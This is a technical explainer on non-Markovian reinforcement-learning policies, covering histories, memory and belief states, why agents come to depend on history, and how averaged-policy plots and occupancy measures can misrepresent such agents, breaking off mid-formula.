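# Non-Markovian policies: how dependence on history affects plotting, explaining and verifying an agent's behaviour

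## What is a non-Markovian policy?

A policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a robot, a program that plays a game or a system that holds a conversation, chooses its actions. A policy is Markovian if its choice depends only on the agent's current situation, and non-Markovian if the choice can also depend on what happened earlier. The name comes from the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied random processes in which the next step depends only on the present.

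A Markovian policy amounts to a table with one entry for each situation. A person can draw this table as a map, look up why the agent acted as it did, or check each entry against a safety requirement. A non-Markovian policy can produce different actions in the same situation if the history differs between runs, so one entry per situation is not enough.

### Agents, states and histories

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Time runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, which comprises everything about it that bears on what happens next. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. The basic model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement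 Learning*, defines it by five elements:

- S, the set of states
- A, the set of actions
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a, s′), the reward for that transition
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, by which a reward loses value for each step of delay

The word "Markov" in the name refers to P and R, which depend only on the current state and action.

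In an MDP the agent sees the state, but in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) it receives only an observation, which may leave out part of the state. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) describes the model with P(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), meaning that the current state and action determine the joint probability of the next state and observation. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for such problems from operations research into artificial intelligence.

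What the agent has to go on at step t is its history, the sequence of observations and actions up to and including the current observation:

hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Some definitions of history, such as Ding's, also include past rewards. A trajectory is the record of one run from the first step to the last.

*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) defines a policy as any function from histories to probabilities over actions. It is usually written π(a | h), the probability of action a after history h. The definition leaves out how the agent works inside, so two agents that give the same probabilities after every history that can occur have the same policy, even if one runs on a neural network and the other on a lookup table. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* makes the same distinction between the agent function, which maps sequences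 of percepts to actions, and the program that implements it.

A policy is Markovian if, for every history, only the current state makes a difference:

π(a | hₜ) = π(a | sₜ)

A policy is non-Markovian if two histories that can both occur end in the same state but lead to different action probabilities. One such pair is enough, even if the policy behaves like a Markovian one everywhere else. Markovian policies are a special case of history-dependent policies. *History Matters* (2026), a paper on multi-agent reinforcement learning, notes that the best history-dependent policy can therefore never earn less reward than the best Markovian one.

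### The corridor example

A sign at the entrance of a corridor reads "left" in 70% of runs and "right" in 30%. The agent then passes through three cells that look exactly alike and reaches a junction, where it must turn in the direction on the sign.

This is a small version of the T-maze, which *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) lists as a classic test of memory and credits to Bakker (2001). *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) formally states the T-maze as a POMDP, and the corridor can be described in the same way. A state consists of the agent's place and the text on the sign. Five places and two texts make ten states, plus an end state after the turn. There are four observations: "left" or "right" at the entrance, "corridor" in all three cells, and "junction".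 The agent can go forward, turn left or turn right, but trying to turn in a cell only bumps it into the wall. A correct turn at the junction earns a reward of 1 and a wrong turn earns 0.

No rule can compute the correct turn from the observation at the junction, because that observation is the same in every run. Such a rule comes down to a single number p, the probability of turning left, which applies after both signs. (Turning is the only way to score, so going forward can be left aside.) The agent then turns correctly with probability

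0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

The success rate is highest at p = 1, when the agent turns left every time and is right in 70% of runs. More training or computing power cannot improve on that while the current observation is the only input. A policy over histories can succeed in every run, because the two histories that lead to the junction differ in their first entry.

### Markovian relative to what?

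An observer above the corridor who can see the sign and the agent at once could still write the successful policy as an ordinary table. In the state (junction, "left") the agent turns left, and in the state (junction, "right") it turns right. The policy is Markovian relative to this full state, but non-Markovian relative to the agent's observation or to a floor plan that records only the agent's location. So we have to specify what counts as the state before we can say whether a policy is non-Markovian.

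The full state is not always enough to predict the agent's action either. For example, an agent might sometimes try to turn in a cell, bump into the wall, and then always turn right at the junction after a bump. Neither the place nor the sign records the bump, so two runs can reach (junction, "left") and end in different turns.

Authors also differ on whether a Markovian policy may depend on the time step. Laroche and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, one that leads back to the same state and one that ends the run. They class a policy that takes the looping action n times and then stops as non-Markovian, since its action changes while the state does not. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) instead counts a policy as Markov even if it uses a different rule at each time step. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k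 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with agents that get several attempts at a task, also lets a "Markovian" policy depend on the number of the attempt. These looser conventions work in a proof, where the author can treat the step number as part of the state. But they can mislead a reader who expects one map of the agent's behaviour, because a policy that is Markov in this sense may need a separate map for every time step. The stricter usage of Laroche and colleagues suits that reader better.

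### Adding memory to the state

An agent that runs for long cannot store its whole history and work through it again at every step. With four observations and three actions there are about 20 billion conceivable histories of ten steps, though most of them could never occur in the corridor. Practical agents keep a summary instead, a memory state m that they update as they go. In a recurrent policy a neural network computes both the update and the action:

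mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

aₜ ~ π(· | oₜ, mₜ)

The first line updates the old memory with the newest observation and the previous action. The second draws an action from probabilities that depend on the current observation and the updated memory. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. Sinha and Mahajan use a close variant, in which what they call the agent state already includes the current observation, and the action depends only on that state. Applying the update repeatedly from the first step makes mₜ a function of the history hₜ, so the two lines together define a policy π(a | h) in the general sense.

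In the corridor, the agent needs a memory with two values, L and R. The update sets the memory to L when the agent observes "left" and to R when it observes "right", and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

| Step | Observation | Memory and action after "left" | Memory and action after "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the sign | L, forward | R, forward |
| 2 to 4 | corridor | L, forward | R, forward |
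| 5 | junction | L, turn left | R, turn right |

If we count the memory as part of the state, the policy is Markovian again. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* describes a system this way, with a global state that pairs the environment's state with the agent's state. This pair, together with the current observation if the state does not already determine it, determines the probabilities of the next pair. For the corridor, a person could draw two floor plans, one for L and one for R, each an ordinary map with one arrow in every place.

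This step is always possible, so it proves little. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* that if the memory may hold complete histories, a policy that is Markovian in its memory can imitate any history-dependent policy. The difficulty is then in interpreting the memory. Two floor plans are easy to read, but a recurrent network's memory is usually a vector of many unlabelled real numbers, with no short list of possible values. Learning that the agent turned left because its memory was L also explains little unless one knows which histories set the memory to L.

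A policy can still look non-Markovian after memory is added to the state, if that memory leaves out information the policy uses. Li and colleagues trained policies on a task in which an early cue determines two later choices, so the agent has to remember two bits of information during a wait. They took a coarse reading of the hidden state of a GRU, a common type of recurrent network, and it captured only 1.06 bits. The rest was in the part of the hidden state that the reading left out. If only the reading had been added to the state, the policy would still have looked non-Markovian.

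Some of the memory may lie outside the agent's software. In a wide corridor, an agent could keep to the left wall after "left" and to the right wall after "right", then use its position at the junction to decide which way to turn. Li and colleagues warn that a policy can store information in the robot's pose, and they use probes to detect it.

### Belief and information states

An agent state can be any summary of the history that the agent updates step by step, even one that omits useful information. Sinha and Mahajan reserve the term information state for a summary z that predicts two things as well as the full history does. For each action, z must give the same expected reward and the same probabilities for the next value of z. The best policy that uses only z then performs as well as the best policy that uses the full history.

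The classic information state is the belief, a probability distribution over the states the environment may be in, given the history. The agent updates it by Bayes' rule. After action a and a new observation o′, the new belief in state s′ is proportional to

Σₛ P(s′, o′ | s, a) b(s)

which adds up, over all the states s in which the agent might have been, the probability of moving to s′ and observing o′. In the corridor the belief before the agent reads the sign is 0.7 for "left" and 0.3 for "right", and the sign turns one of these into 1. If fog hid the sign, the belief would stay at 0.7 and 0.3 as far as the junction, and the agent should turn left. Sinha and Mahajan name two drawbacks of the belief. It is costly to compute, and it requires the transition probabilities, which an agent that learns by trial and error does not have.

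Sinha and Mahajan's conditions guarantee good performance but are not necessary for it, so an agent can do well with less than an information state. In the corridor, the belief also tracks which of the three cells the agent is in, because that determines whether the next observation will be "corridor" or "junction". The two-valued memory does not count cells, so the memory and the current observation together fail the second condition, but the agent still turns correctly every time.

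Li and colleagues base their measure of memory on this gap. It measures how much information an agent must remember to reproduce a given behaviour, excluding information that would only help it predict the environment. By this measure, the agent must remember about 0.88 bits in the three corridor cells, which is the entropy of a 70/30 sign. But the agent goes forward in those cells whatever the sign read, so its behaviour there doesn't show that it remembers anything.

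### Forms that such policies take

The simplest non-Markovian policy uses a fixed window of recent observations. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) notes that programs that learn Atari games usually receive a stack of past screens. The policy can't use any observation older than the window. In the corridor, the sign is four steps behind the agent at the junction, so a window of five observations solves the task, but a window of four does no better than the current observation alone.

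Recurrent networks have no fixed limit in principle on how far back they can remember, though training may not make them retain the relevant information. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process many past steps at once and weigh them by learned attention. *A transformer-based deep reinforcement learning approach to spatial navigation* (2024) applies a small two-layer transformer to past observations in a simulated water maze, where the agent has a narrow field of view and must find a hidden platform. A transformer's context is still finite, so *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2023) includes tests in T-mazes much longer than the effective context, with the clue visible only at the first step.

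A finite-state controller has a finite set of memory nodes, with a rule for acting and a rule for moving between nodes. The L and R of the corridor form a controller with two nodes. A policy that depends on the clock, like the loop of Laroche and colleagues, needs only a counter. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) explicitly allows part of the agent state to hold clock readings or random numbers unrelated to the environment.

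Other policies have memory because they switch between sub-policies. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced options, courses of action that each have a policy and a stopping condition. They observed that even if every option and the rule for selecting options are Markov, the resulting policy over single actions is "unlikely to be Markov" when options last for several steps. In the corridor, one option could be "walk to the junction and turn left" and the other "walk to the junction and turn right". Each needs only the current observation. An agent that picks one of them at the sign has a non-Markovian policy overall, and its only memory is which option is running. The same is true of an agent that tosses a coin at the start of each run to choose between two Markovian policies.

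Agents that keep learning also carry information from one run to the next. Laroche and colleagues exclude this from their definition by requiring the memory to reset at the start of every run, and they treat the agent in each run as a separate policy.

### Policy, environment and reward

"Non-Markovian" can also describe environments and rewards, and the three uses are independent. Kar and colleagues define a non-Markovian decision process as one in which the next observation and the reward may both depend on everything that has happened so far. Their example is a chatbot whose environment is the user. The meaning of a user's "yes" depends on the question before it, and the user's satisfaction with a reply depends on the whole conversation.

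These labels, too, depend on the choice of state. If the state is one of the ten full states, the corridor's transitions and reward are both Markovian. If the state is only the agent's place, the transitions are still Markovian, since a step forward from the second cell always leads to the third, but the reward is non-Markovian, because the reward for a left turn depends on a sign the agent passed four steps earlier. If the state is only the current observation, the transitions are non-Markovian as well, because "corridor" is followed by "corridor" after the first two cells and by "junction" after the third.

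An agent that always turns left has a Markovian policy under any of these descriptions, no matter how much history the task requires. The loop of Laroche and colleagues is the opposite case, because the environment has a single state, which the agent sees in full, but the agent's policy depends on a count. They note that an ordinary MDP like this one always has an optimal Markovian policy, so counting cannot raise the agent's expected reward above that of the best memoryless policy.

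## Why do agents come to act on their history?

Every Markov decision process (MDP) has an optimal Markovian policy. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) cites this classical result from Martin Puterman's textbook on MDPs. The policy can also be deterministic, which means it always takes the same action in the same state.

To see why, let V(s) be the largest expected reward that an agent can still collect from state s. Since P and R ignore the past, V(s) is the same after every history that ends in s. The best action is the one that maximises

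Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

and nothing in this sum depends on the history. A random choice between actions earns an average of their values, which cannot exceed the best of them. If runs have a fixed length, the number of remaining steps also matters, so the result then holds only for policies that may depend on the time step.

The result relies on five assumptions:

- The agent observes the full state.
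- The policy has to suit only one MDP, with fixed transition probabilities and rewards.
- The reward depends only on the current transition.
- The aim is the expected total reward, an average over runs.
- The environment reacts to the agent's actions, but not to the policy behind them.

If any of these fails, memory can be worth having. Some agents also come to act on their history when all five hold.

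### Hidden states

In the cart-pole task, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged on top of it. The full state includes the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity. If the agent observes only the cart's position and the pole's angle, an upright pole looks the same whether it is falling left or right, although the two cases need opposite pushes. The agent can work out which way the pole is moving by comparing the last two angles, so a very short memory is enough here.

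Other gaps in an agent's observations take more history to fill. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* includes simulated walking robots that sense only their velocities, which they have to add up over time to estimate their positions. But missing information may make little difference. The same paper notes that agents without memory do well on a version of cart-pole with random noise added to the observations.

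An agent that observes the full state can also lose part of it when its neural network compresses the state into a limited set of features. *On learning history-based policies for controlling Markov decision processes* (Patil, Mahajan and Precup, 2024) illustrates this with an MDP that has four states and a feature with only two values. The optimal policy uses three different actions, but a table with one action per feature value can hold only two. From a given state, each action leads to one of only two next states, so an agent that knows where it started and remembers its last state needs just one bit per step to work out its current state. That memory lets it follow the optimal policy exactly.

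### Unknown tasks

Meta-reinforcement learning trains one agent on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to new ones. The agent does not know in advance which task it faces, so it has to infer the task during the run.

Suppose we remove the sign from the corridor and give the agent ten attempts in each run. The correct side is the same for all ten attempts, and in 70% of runs it is the left. After each turn the agent learns whether it was right. If it always turns left, it succeeds seven times out of ten on average. If it starts with left and switches to the other side only if that fails, it succeeds ten times in 70% of runs and nine times in the rest, or 9.7 times on average. From the second attempt on, its action at the junction depends on whether the first attempt succeeded.

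Either version of this task has a simple Markovian solution on its own, so the agent needs memory only to identify which version it faces. We can treat the unknown task as a hidden part of the state that stays constant during a run. The problem is then a POMDP in which the agent holds a belief over the possible tasks. The weights of the agent's network can stay fixed throughout, since the agent adapts by updating its memory state.

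Real conversations have a similar structure. In Kar and colleagues' chatbot example, the agent state may record what the user wants, which varies between conversations and may only become clear after several exchanges.

### Rewards that depend on the past

An agent starts in the middle of three places in a row, with a key in the left place and a locked door in the right. The run ends at the door, with a reward of 1 if the agent has the key and 0 otherwise. The agent can succeed in three steps (left, right, right), but it has to move left from the middle the first time and right the second time. If it follows a map with one fixed arrow in the middle, it either walks straight to the door without the key or goes back and forth between the middle and the key forever.

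Randomness can partly replace memory. If the agent goes left from the middle with probability 0.9 each time, it succeeds in 90% of runs, but the successful runs take 21 steps on average. The agent would need no memory if the key lay between the start and the door, because it would pick up the key on the way.

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues) describes several tasks in which reward depends on history. They take place in a two-dimensional space, and the state contains only the agent's position. In "Key", a treasure zone gives a reward of 1 per step, but only after the agent has visited the key zone. In "Timer", the treasure gives a reward of -1 per step for the first 50 steps and 1 per step afterwards. In "Charger", the treasure's reward rises by 0.02 for every step the agent has spent in a charging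 zone, up to a maximum of 1. The agent therefore has to keep track of whether it has visited the key zone in the first task, the time in the second and its accumulated charge in the third.

All of these rewards can be written as R(s, a, k), where k is hidden information that changes according to its own rule:

kₜ₊₁ = δ(kₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

If the agent receives k as part of its state, the reward is Markovian again, and so is some optimal policy. Early and colleagues trained recurrent networks to infer both k and the reward from only the total score of each trajectory. Agents trained with the networks' estimate of k did as well as agents that had access to the true values, and sometimes better.

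The scores in these experiments came from programmed reward functions, but the method is meant for human judges. Someone watching a video of a robot may judge a late step based partly on earlier ones, either because the order of the steps matters or because mood and quirks of memory affect their judgment. An agent trained on such scores can do better by acting on its history, even if the physical task doesn't require it.

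### Aims that concern a single run

The classical result concerns an average over runs, which can be good even when many runs are bad. Mutti and colleagues studied this problem in maximum-entropy exploration, where an agent receives no reward and tries to visit all states as evenly as possible, as measured by entropy, often to prepare for later tasks.

Let d be the share of time an agent spends in each state during one run, and let H be the entropy. Earlier work maximised H(E[d]), the entropy of d after averaging it over infinitely many runs. Mutti and colleagues show that Markovian policies can do this if they can choose actions at random. They argue that the agent should instead maximise E[H(d)], the average entropy of a single run, because in practice it can explore for only a limited number of runs.

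In their example, an agent starts between two rooms and has just enough time to see all of both. If it tosses a coin whenever it stands in the middle, it sees both rooms in only half of its runs, and otherwise sees one room twice. If we measure entropy only by room, the visits pooled over all runs are split equally, so their entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. But a single run has an entropy of 1 bit if the agent sees both rooms and 0 if it sees only one, so the average per run is 0.5 bits. An agent that remembers which room it has seen can go to the other one next, so it reaches 1 bit in every run.

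Mutti and colleagues prove that this advantage is general. In any finite environment, and after any history, some deterministic non-Markovian policy achieves the best possible expected entropy for the run. Markovian policies do strictly worse wherever the best of them has to choose at random. Such a policy randomises because the current state does not show what the agent has already visited, and some of its random choices are wrong.

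An agent can sometimes use a clock instead of this memory. In the two rooms, an agent with fixed travel times could go left at the start and right at the halfway point. Mutti and colleagues count such a time-dependent policy as Markovian, so their examples of a gap between time-dependent and non-Markovian policies need an environment with some randomness, where the agent can no longer work out from the time where it has been.

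They also computed the best policies for two small environments with three states each. One is a simplified version of the two rooms, in which a window of two steps is enough for a perfect result. In the other, called River Swim, the far state is hard to reach. The policies with and without memory reached it equally well, but only the one with memory then balanced its visits to the other states. In River Swim, any window shorter than the whole run gives a worse result than the full history.

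The drawback is that the best policy is hard to find. A direct method treats every possible history as a separate state, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. Mutti and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They suggest approximations, such as a limited window of history, a recurrent network, or a running count of visits that gradually gives older visits less weight. An agent trained for this aim will therefore probably use a simplified memory, and its behaviour may not be optimal.

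### Promises and threats

An agent may also need memory because someone else is responding to its policy. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal, who pays for work, and an agent, who does it. The principal sees the results of the work but not the agent's actions. It commits in advance to a payment policy. The agent then chooses the actions that bring it the most over the whole run, rather than learning by trial and error as the title suggests. In this model, the principal's policy is the one that benefits from memory.

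The example involves two jobs. In the first, the agent can either do nothing or make an effort that costs it 1/4 and is worth 1 to the principal. Either way, it reaches the same state for the second job, where careful work costs it 1/2 and always gives a result worth 2 to the principal. Careless work costs it 1/8 and gives that result half the time.

The principal can't tell careful work from lucky careless work, so to get careful work it has to pay 3/4 for the good result. At any lower payment the agent would prefer to be careless. At 3/4, careful work on the second job brings the agent a profit of 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, and careless work also brings 1/2 × 3/4 − 1/8 = 1/4. The model assumes that an agent with equally good options picks the one the principal wants.

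Under a Markovian policy, the offer for the second job is the same whatever happened in the first. The agent can count on its profit, so the principal has to pay another 1/4 for the first effort and earns

(1 − 1/4) + (2 − 3/4) = 2

A history-dependent policy pays nothing for the first job and offers the 3/4 for the second only if the agent made the first effort. The profit on the second job now covers the cost of the first, and the principal earns

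1 + (2 − 3/4) = 9/4

The agent complies, so the principal never has to withhold the payment. Someone who watched only these runs would see the same offer for the second job every time and could mistake the policy for a Markovian one.

The threat also works only if the principal can commit to it. If the agent skipped the first effort, the principal would lose by withholding the second payment, so without a binding policy it would prefer to pay. Bollini and colleagues point out that other models require the principal's contract to be optimal in every state, which rules out threats and makes Markovian policies sufficient.

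The principal needs little memory. Bollini and colleagues prove that some optimal policy depends only on the time step, the current state and one number, the "promise", which is the amount the agent can still expect to gain. In the example, the promise at the start of the second job is 1/4 after an effort and 0 otherwise. History-dependent policies are also easier to compute here, the reverse of what Mutti and colleagues found for exploration. Finding even a nearly optimal Markovian policy is NP-hard, but an algorithm can find a nearly optimal history-dependent one in polynomial time.

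### Dependence that the task does not require

The classical result guarantees that at least one optimal policy is Markovian, but history-dependent policies may do equally well. If two routes around a pillar are equally long, a recurrent network can choose between them based on something irrelevant it observed earlier. Both routes earn the same reward, so the reward alone does not favour removing this dependence during training.

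Imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict the actions in recorded demonstrations, can encourage an agent to act on its history. Suppose that half the demonstrators always pass pillars on the left and the other half always pass them on the right. At the second pillar, a network without memory can at best assign 50% to each side, whereas a network with memory can use the demonstrator's choice at the first pillar to predict the side with certainty. Training therefore rewards the network for inferring which kind of demonstrator it is imitating, even though passing on either side would be fine for the task.

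A network may also learn to copy its own previous action, because most demonstrations contain long stretches in which the demonstrator repeats one action. If the corridor had 99 cells instead of three, the rule "repeat the last action" would correctly predict 99 of the 100 recorded actions after the entrance. An agent that followed this rule would still fail in every run, because it would never turn at the junction.

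In the corridor, the current observation is just as easy to use, so a network could easily learn the right rule instead. The risk is greater with camera images. A car at a red light brakes for many steps in a row, and the previous action is a much simpler cue than a small light in the image. A network that relies on this cue may keep braking after the light turns green. Removing past actions from the input doesn't always help, since a sequence of past images also shows whether the car was moving. Removing all history prevents the network from copying the previous action, but also removes any past information the task requires.

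Developers also give networks memory because it helps with training. Patil and colleagues tested this on six simulated control tasks in which the agent observes the full state. They replaced the ordinary layers of a standard agent with a recurrent network, which they also trained to predict rewards and next states. Over 50 runs per task, their agent learned faster and reached higher rewards than the standard agent. It also beat a memoryless method that makes similar predictions, so the predictions alone probably don't explain the gain.

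The benchmark paper similarly reports that recurrent agents with incomplete observations did better than memoryless agents with the full state in several simulated robot tasks, including one with a four-legged robot that sensed only positions. The memoryless agents had more information, so the need to make up for missing information can't explain the difference. In another task, the researchers used a recurrent network even for the agent whose input included everything worth remembering, because it learned better with one. Recurrent networks can also use their memory to plan ahead in fully observed games. An agent's having a memory is therefore weak evidence that its task requires one.

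### Testing whether memory helps in a task

To separate the benefit of memory from these side effects, *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* compares agents that receive different amounts of information. An agent that receives only the ordinary observations sets a lower reference score, and one that receives more of the state sets an upper one. The researchers keep other factors, such as the training algorithm and network size, as equal as possible. They call a task "memory-improvable" if there is a clear gap between the two scores. They then test agents with memory, which should close part of the gap.

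The upper score depends on what the better-informed agent receives. In the benchmark's Battleship game, the ordinary observation shows only whether the last shot hit a ship. A "perfect memory" version shows the results of all earlier shots, and a full-state version also shows where the ships are. An agent that learns to remember should be able to match the perfect-memory score, but it may never match the full-state score, because memory cannot reveal a ship it has not yet hit.

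An agent can therefore do better with the full state than with its ordinary observations even when memory would not help. In the corridor, the agent succeeds in 70% of runs with ordinary observations and 100% with the full state. If fog hides the sign, both rates stay the same, but memory is useless. Testing an agent with perfect memory would distinguish the two cases, because it would succeed in 100% of runs without the fog and 70% with it.

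For the tasks in the final suite, the gap was checked by also training three types of memory agent, two recurrent and one transformer, with 30 runs per setting. In every task, all three scored above the agent with ordinary observations and below the better-informed one, which suggests that memory helped.

The results still depend on training settings, including the width of the network and the number of copies of the environment run in parallel. An earlier benchmark, POPGym, had suggested that memory does not help in games such as Battleship. The newer paper attributes the disagreement to small differences in testing, and notes that many earlier studies did not tune their settings for each task. If the better-informed agent does no better, the reason may therefore be only that it was poorly trained.

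## What does an ordinary plot show when the policy has memory?

People usually show an agent's behaviour by drawing its surroundings and marking each place with what the agent does there. An arrow plot puts one arrow in every cell of a floor plan. A heat map colours each cell by the probability of an action, such as turning left. A value map colours each cell by its value, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines as the expected discounted return (total reward) from that state onwards. The interface in *Why?* (2021) combines overviews of the policy and the state values with bar charts of how often the agent takes each action.

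All of these plots have one entry per state. For a Markovian policy, the entry is π(a | s). A non-Markovian policy has a probability π(a | h) for every history h, but π(a | s) is undefined until we specify which history ending in s we mean. In the key-and-door task, for example, the agent goes left from the middle place on its first visit and right on its second, so no single arrow is correct for both visits.

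Value maps have the same problem, and Laroche and colleagues note that a non-Markovian policy has no clear state value function. Their example has a single state. If the agent loops twice and then exits, each loop earns 1 and γ is 0.9, then that state has a value of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 before the first loop, 1 before the second and 0 before the exit.

### The averaged policy

Such a plot is still easy to make from recorded runs. For each state, one divides the number of times the agent took each action by the number of times it was in that state. The result looks like any other plot, but it shows the averaged policy, which may differ from the agent's own.

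The exact definition uses the occupancy measure μ, the expected discounted number of times the agent visits each state-action pair:

μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Adding this up over the actions gives μ(s), the expected discounted number of visits to the state. The averaged policy is then

π̃(a | s) = μ(s, a) / μ(s)

*Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022) uses the same division to recover a policy from visit frequencies, and assumes that the agent visits every state. The plot has to stay blank wherever μ(s) is 0.

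We can also write the averaged policy as

π̃(a | s) = Σₕ w(h | s) π(a | h)

where the sum runs over the histories that end in s, and w(h | s) is the share of visits to s that come with history h. These weights depend on the environment and on the agent's earlier actions. The plot therefore mixes the agent's policy with the conditions under which someone recorded it.

Laroche and colleagues prove that an agent following π̃ has the same occupancy measure as the original agent. The theorem requires only that the occupancy measure is σ-finite, meaning that the state-action pairs can be divided into countably many groups, each with a finite expected number of visits. Any discount factor γ below 1 guarantees this, because the total discounted visits cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ).

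For a finite environment, the reason is short. Let p₁(s′) be the probability that a run starts in s′. Then the visits of any policy, with or without memory, satisfy

μ(s′) = p₁(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ μ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

because the next state depends only on the current state and action. If we replace μ(s, a) with μ(s) π̃(a | s), we get the equation for the visits of an agent that follows π̃. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, recall that this equation has only one solution when γ is below 1. The two agents must therefore have the same visits.

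The theorem can fail without the condition. Suppose γ is 1 and an agent in the one-state environment tosses a coin at the start of each run to decide whether to exit at once or loop forever. It exits in half of its runs. No memoryless agent can do the same, because a memoryless agent eventually exits if it has any chance of exiting at each step, and never exits otherwise.

The result is older than the 2022 paper. According to *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* (Laroche and Tachet Des Combes, 2023), textbooks have reported it for decades for countable sets of states and actions. The 2023 paper extends it to continuous sets. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2019) uses related results that go back to 1988. It studies agents that must maximise one expected total while keeping others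 above fixed limits. It first shows that some history-dependent policy is optimal, then replaces that policy with a memoryless one that is just as good.

This works because an expected return depends only on the occupancy measure:

expected return = Σₛ,ₐ μ(s, a) r(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s. The same is true of expected energy use and the expected time in a dangerous area. But the occupancy measure does not record the order of visits or how they are spread over different runs, so the averaged policy can produce quite different trajectories.

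### Two loops before the exit

The agent that loops twice and then exits has the occupancy measure

μ(loop) = 1 + 0.9 = 1.9

μ(exit) = 0.9² = 0.81

Its averaged policy therefore loops with probability 1.9 / 2.71 ≈ 0.701. An agent that follows this policy makes 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.701) ≈ 2.71 discounted visits to the state, which agrees with the theorem. If each loop earns 1, both agents have an expected return of 1.9.

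Every run of the original agent consists of two loops and an exit. The other agent produces such a run with probability

0.701² × 0.299 ≈ 0.15

The agent that follows the plot exits at once in 30% of runs, exits after one loop in 21%, and loops at least three times in 34%. If the battery lasts for only three loops, this agent runs out of power in 24% of runs, while the original agent never does.

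Even the average number of loops differs, at 2.35 instead of 2, because the theorem preserves discounted visits. According to Laroche and colleagues, an estimate from recorded data must weight each step by its discount, because plain counts bias the result. Here plain counts would give a looping probability of 2/3. An agent that loops with that probability makes two loops on average, but its expected return is only 1.67. A plot should therefore state how its maker weighted the data.

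The value map also depends on the method. The averaged policy has a value of 1.9 on every visit to the state, because it has no memory of earlier loops. Averaging what the original agent still earned after each of its three visits instead gives (1.9 + 1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.97. Both methods are reasonable, but a reader can't tell from either number what to expect after the first loop.

### The corridor

A floor plan of the corridor, made from recorded runs of the successful agent, has a forward arrow at the entrance and in each of the three cells. At the junction, it shows 70% left and 30% right. The agent's choice is never random, but the plan makes it look as if the agent picks a side at random, favouring the left.

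An agent that followed the plot would turn left with probability 0.7 regardless of the sign, and would succeed with probability

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

It would do worse than an agent that always turns left, which succeeds in 70% of runs, and far worse than the real agent, which always succeeds.

This is consistent with the theorem, which is about states. If we average over the full states, which include the text on the sign, the averaged policy is identical to the original and succeeds in every run. The floor plan merges the two junction states into one observation, so an agent that follows it can't tell them apart.

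Müller and Montúfar describe this limit geometrically. If a memoryless agent sees the full state, its possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides that linear equations and inequalities define. If the agent sees only observations, its occupancy measure must also satisfy polynomial constraints. For the corridor we can write the constraint out. Let L and R be the two junction states. An agent that sees only "junction" must turn left with the same probability in both, so (leaving out the discount)

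μ(L, left) × μ(R, right) = μ(L, right) × μ(R, left)

For the agent that follows the plot, this is 0.49 × 0.09 = 0.21 × 0.21, which is correct. For the real agent, the left side is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the right side is 0, so no policy that depends only on the current observation can have the real agent's occupancy measure.

The plot gives the correct frequencies. An agent that follows it turns left in 70% of runs and right in 30%, matching the recordings, but it sometimes turns the wrong way for a particular run.

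If the sign reads "left" in half of the runs instead of 70%, the plot changes to 50% left and 50% right, even though the real agent still obeys the sign and its policy is the same. The table compares this agent with three others.

| Agent | Plot at junction, 70/30 sign | Success | Plot at junction, 50/50 sign | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the sign | 70% left | 100% | 50% left | 100% |
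| Does the opposite | 30% left | 0% | 50% left | 0% |
| Turns left with probability 0.7 | 70% left | 58% | 70% left | 50% |
| Always turns left | 100% left | 70% | 100% left | 50% |

With the 50/50 sign, the plot is the same for an agent that always succeeds and one that always fails. More recordings would only make the 50% estimate more precise. Each memoryless agent's plot stays the same under both signs. All of that agent's histories at the junction lead to the same probabilities, so the weights make no difference.

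### Why not plot every history?

A plot with one entry per history would show the policy exactly. But at step t, with |O| possible observations and |A| actions, there are

|O|ᵗ × |A|ᵗ⁻¹

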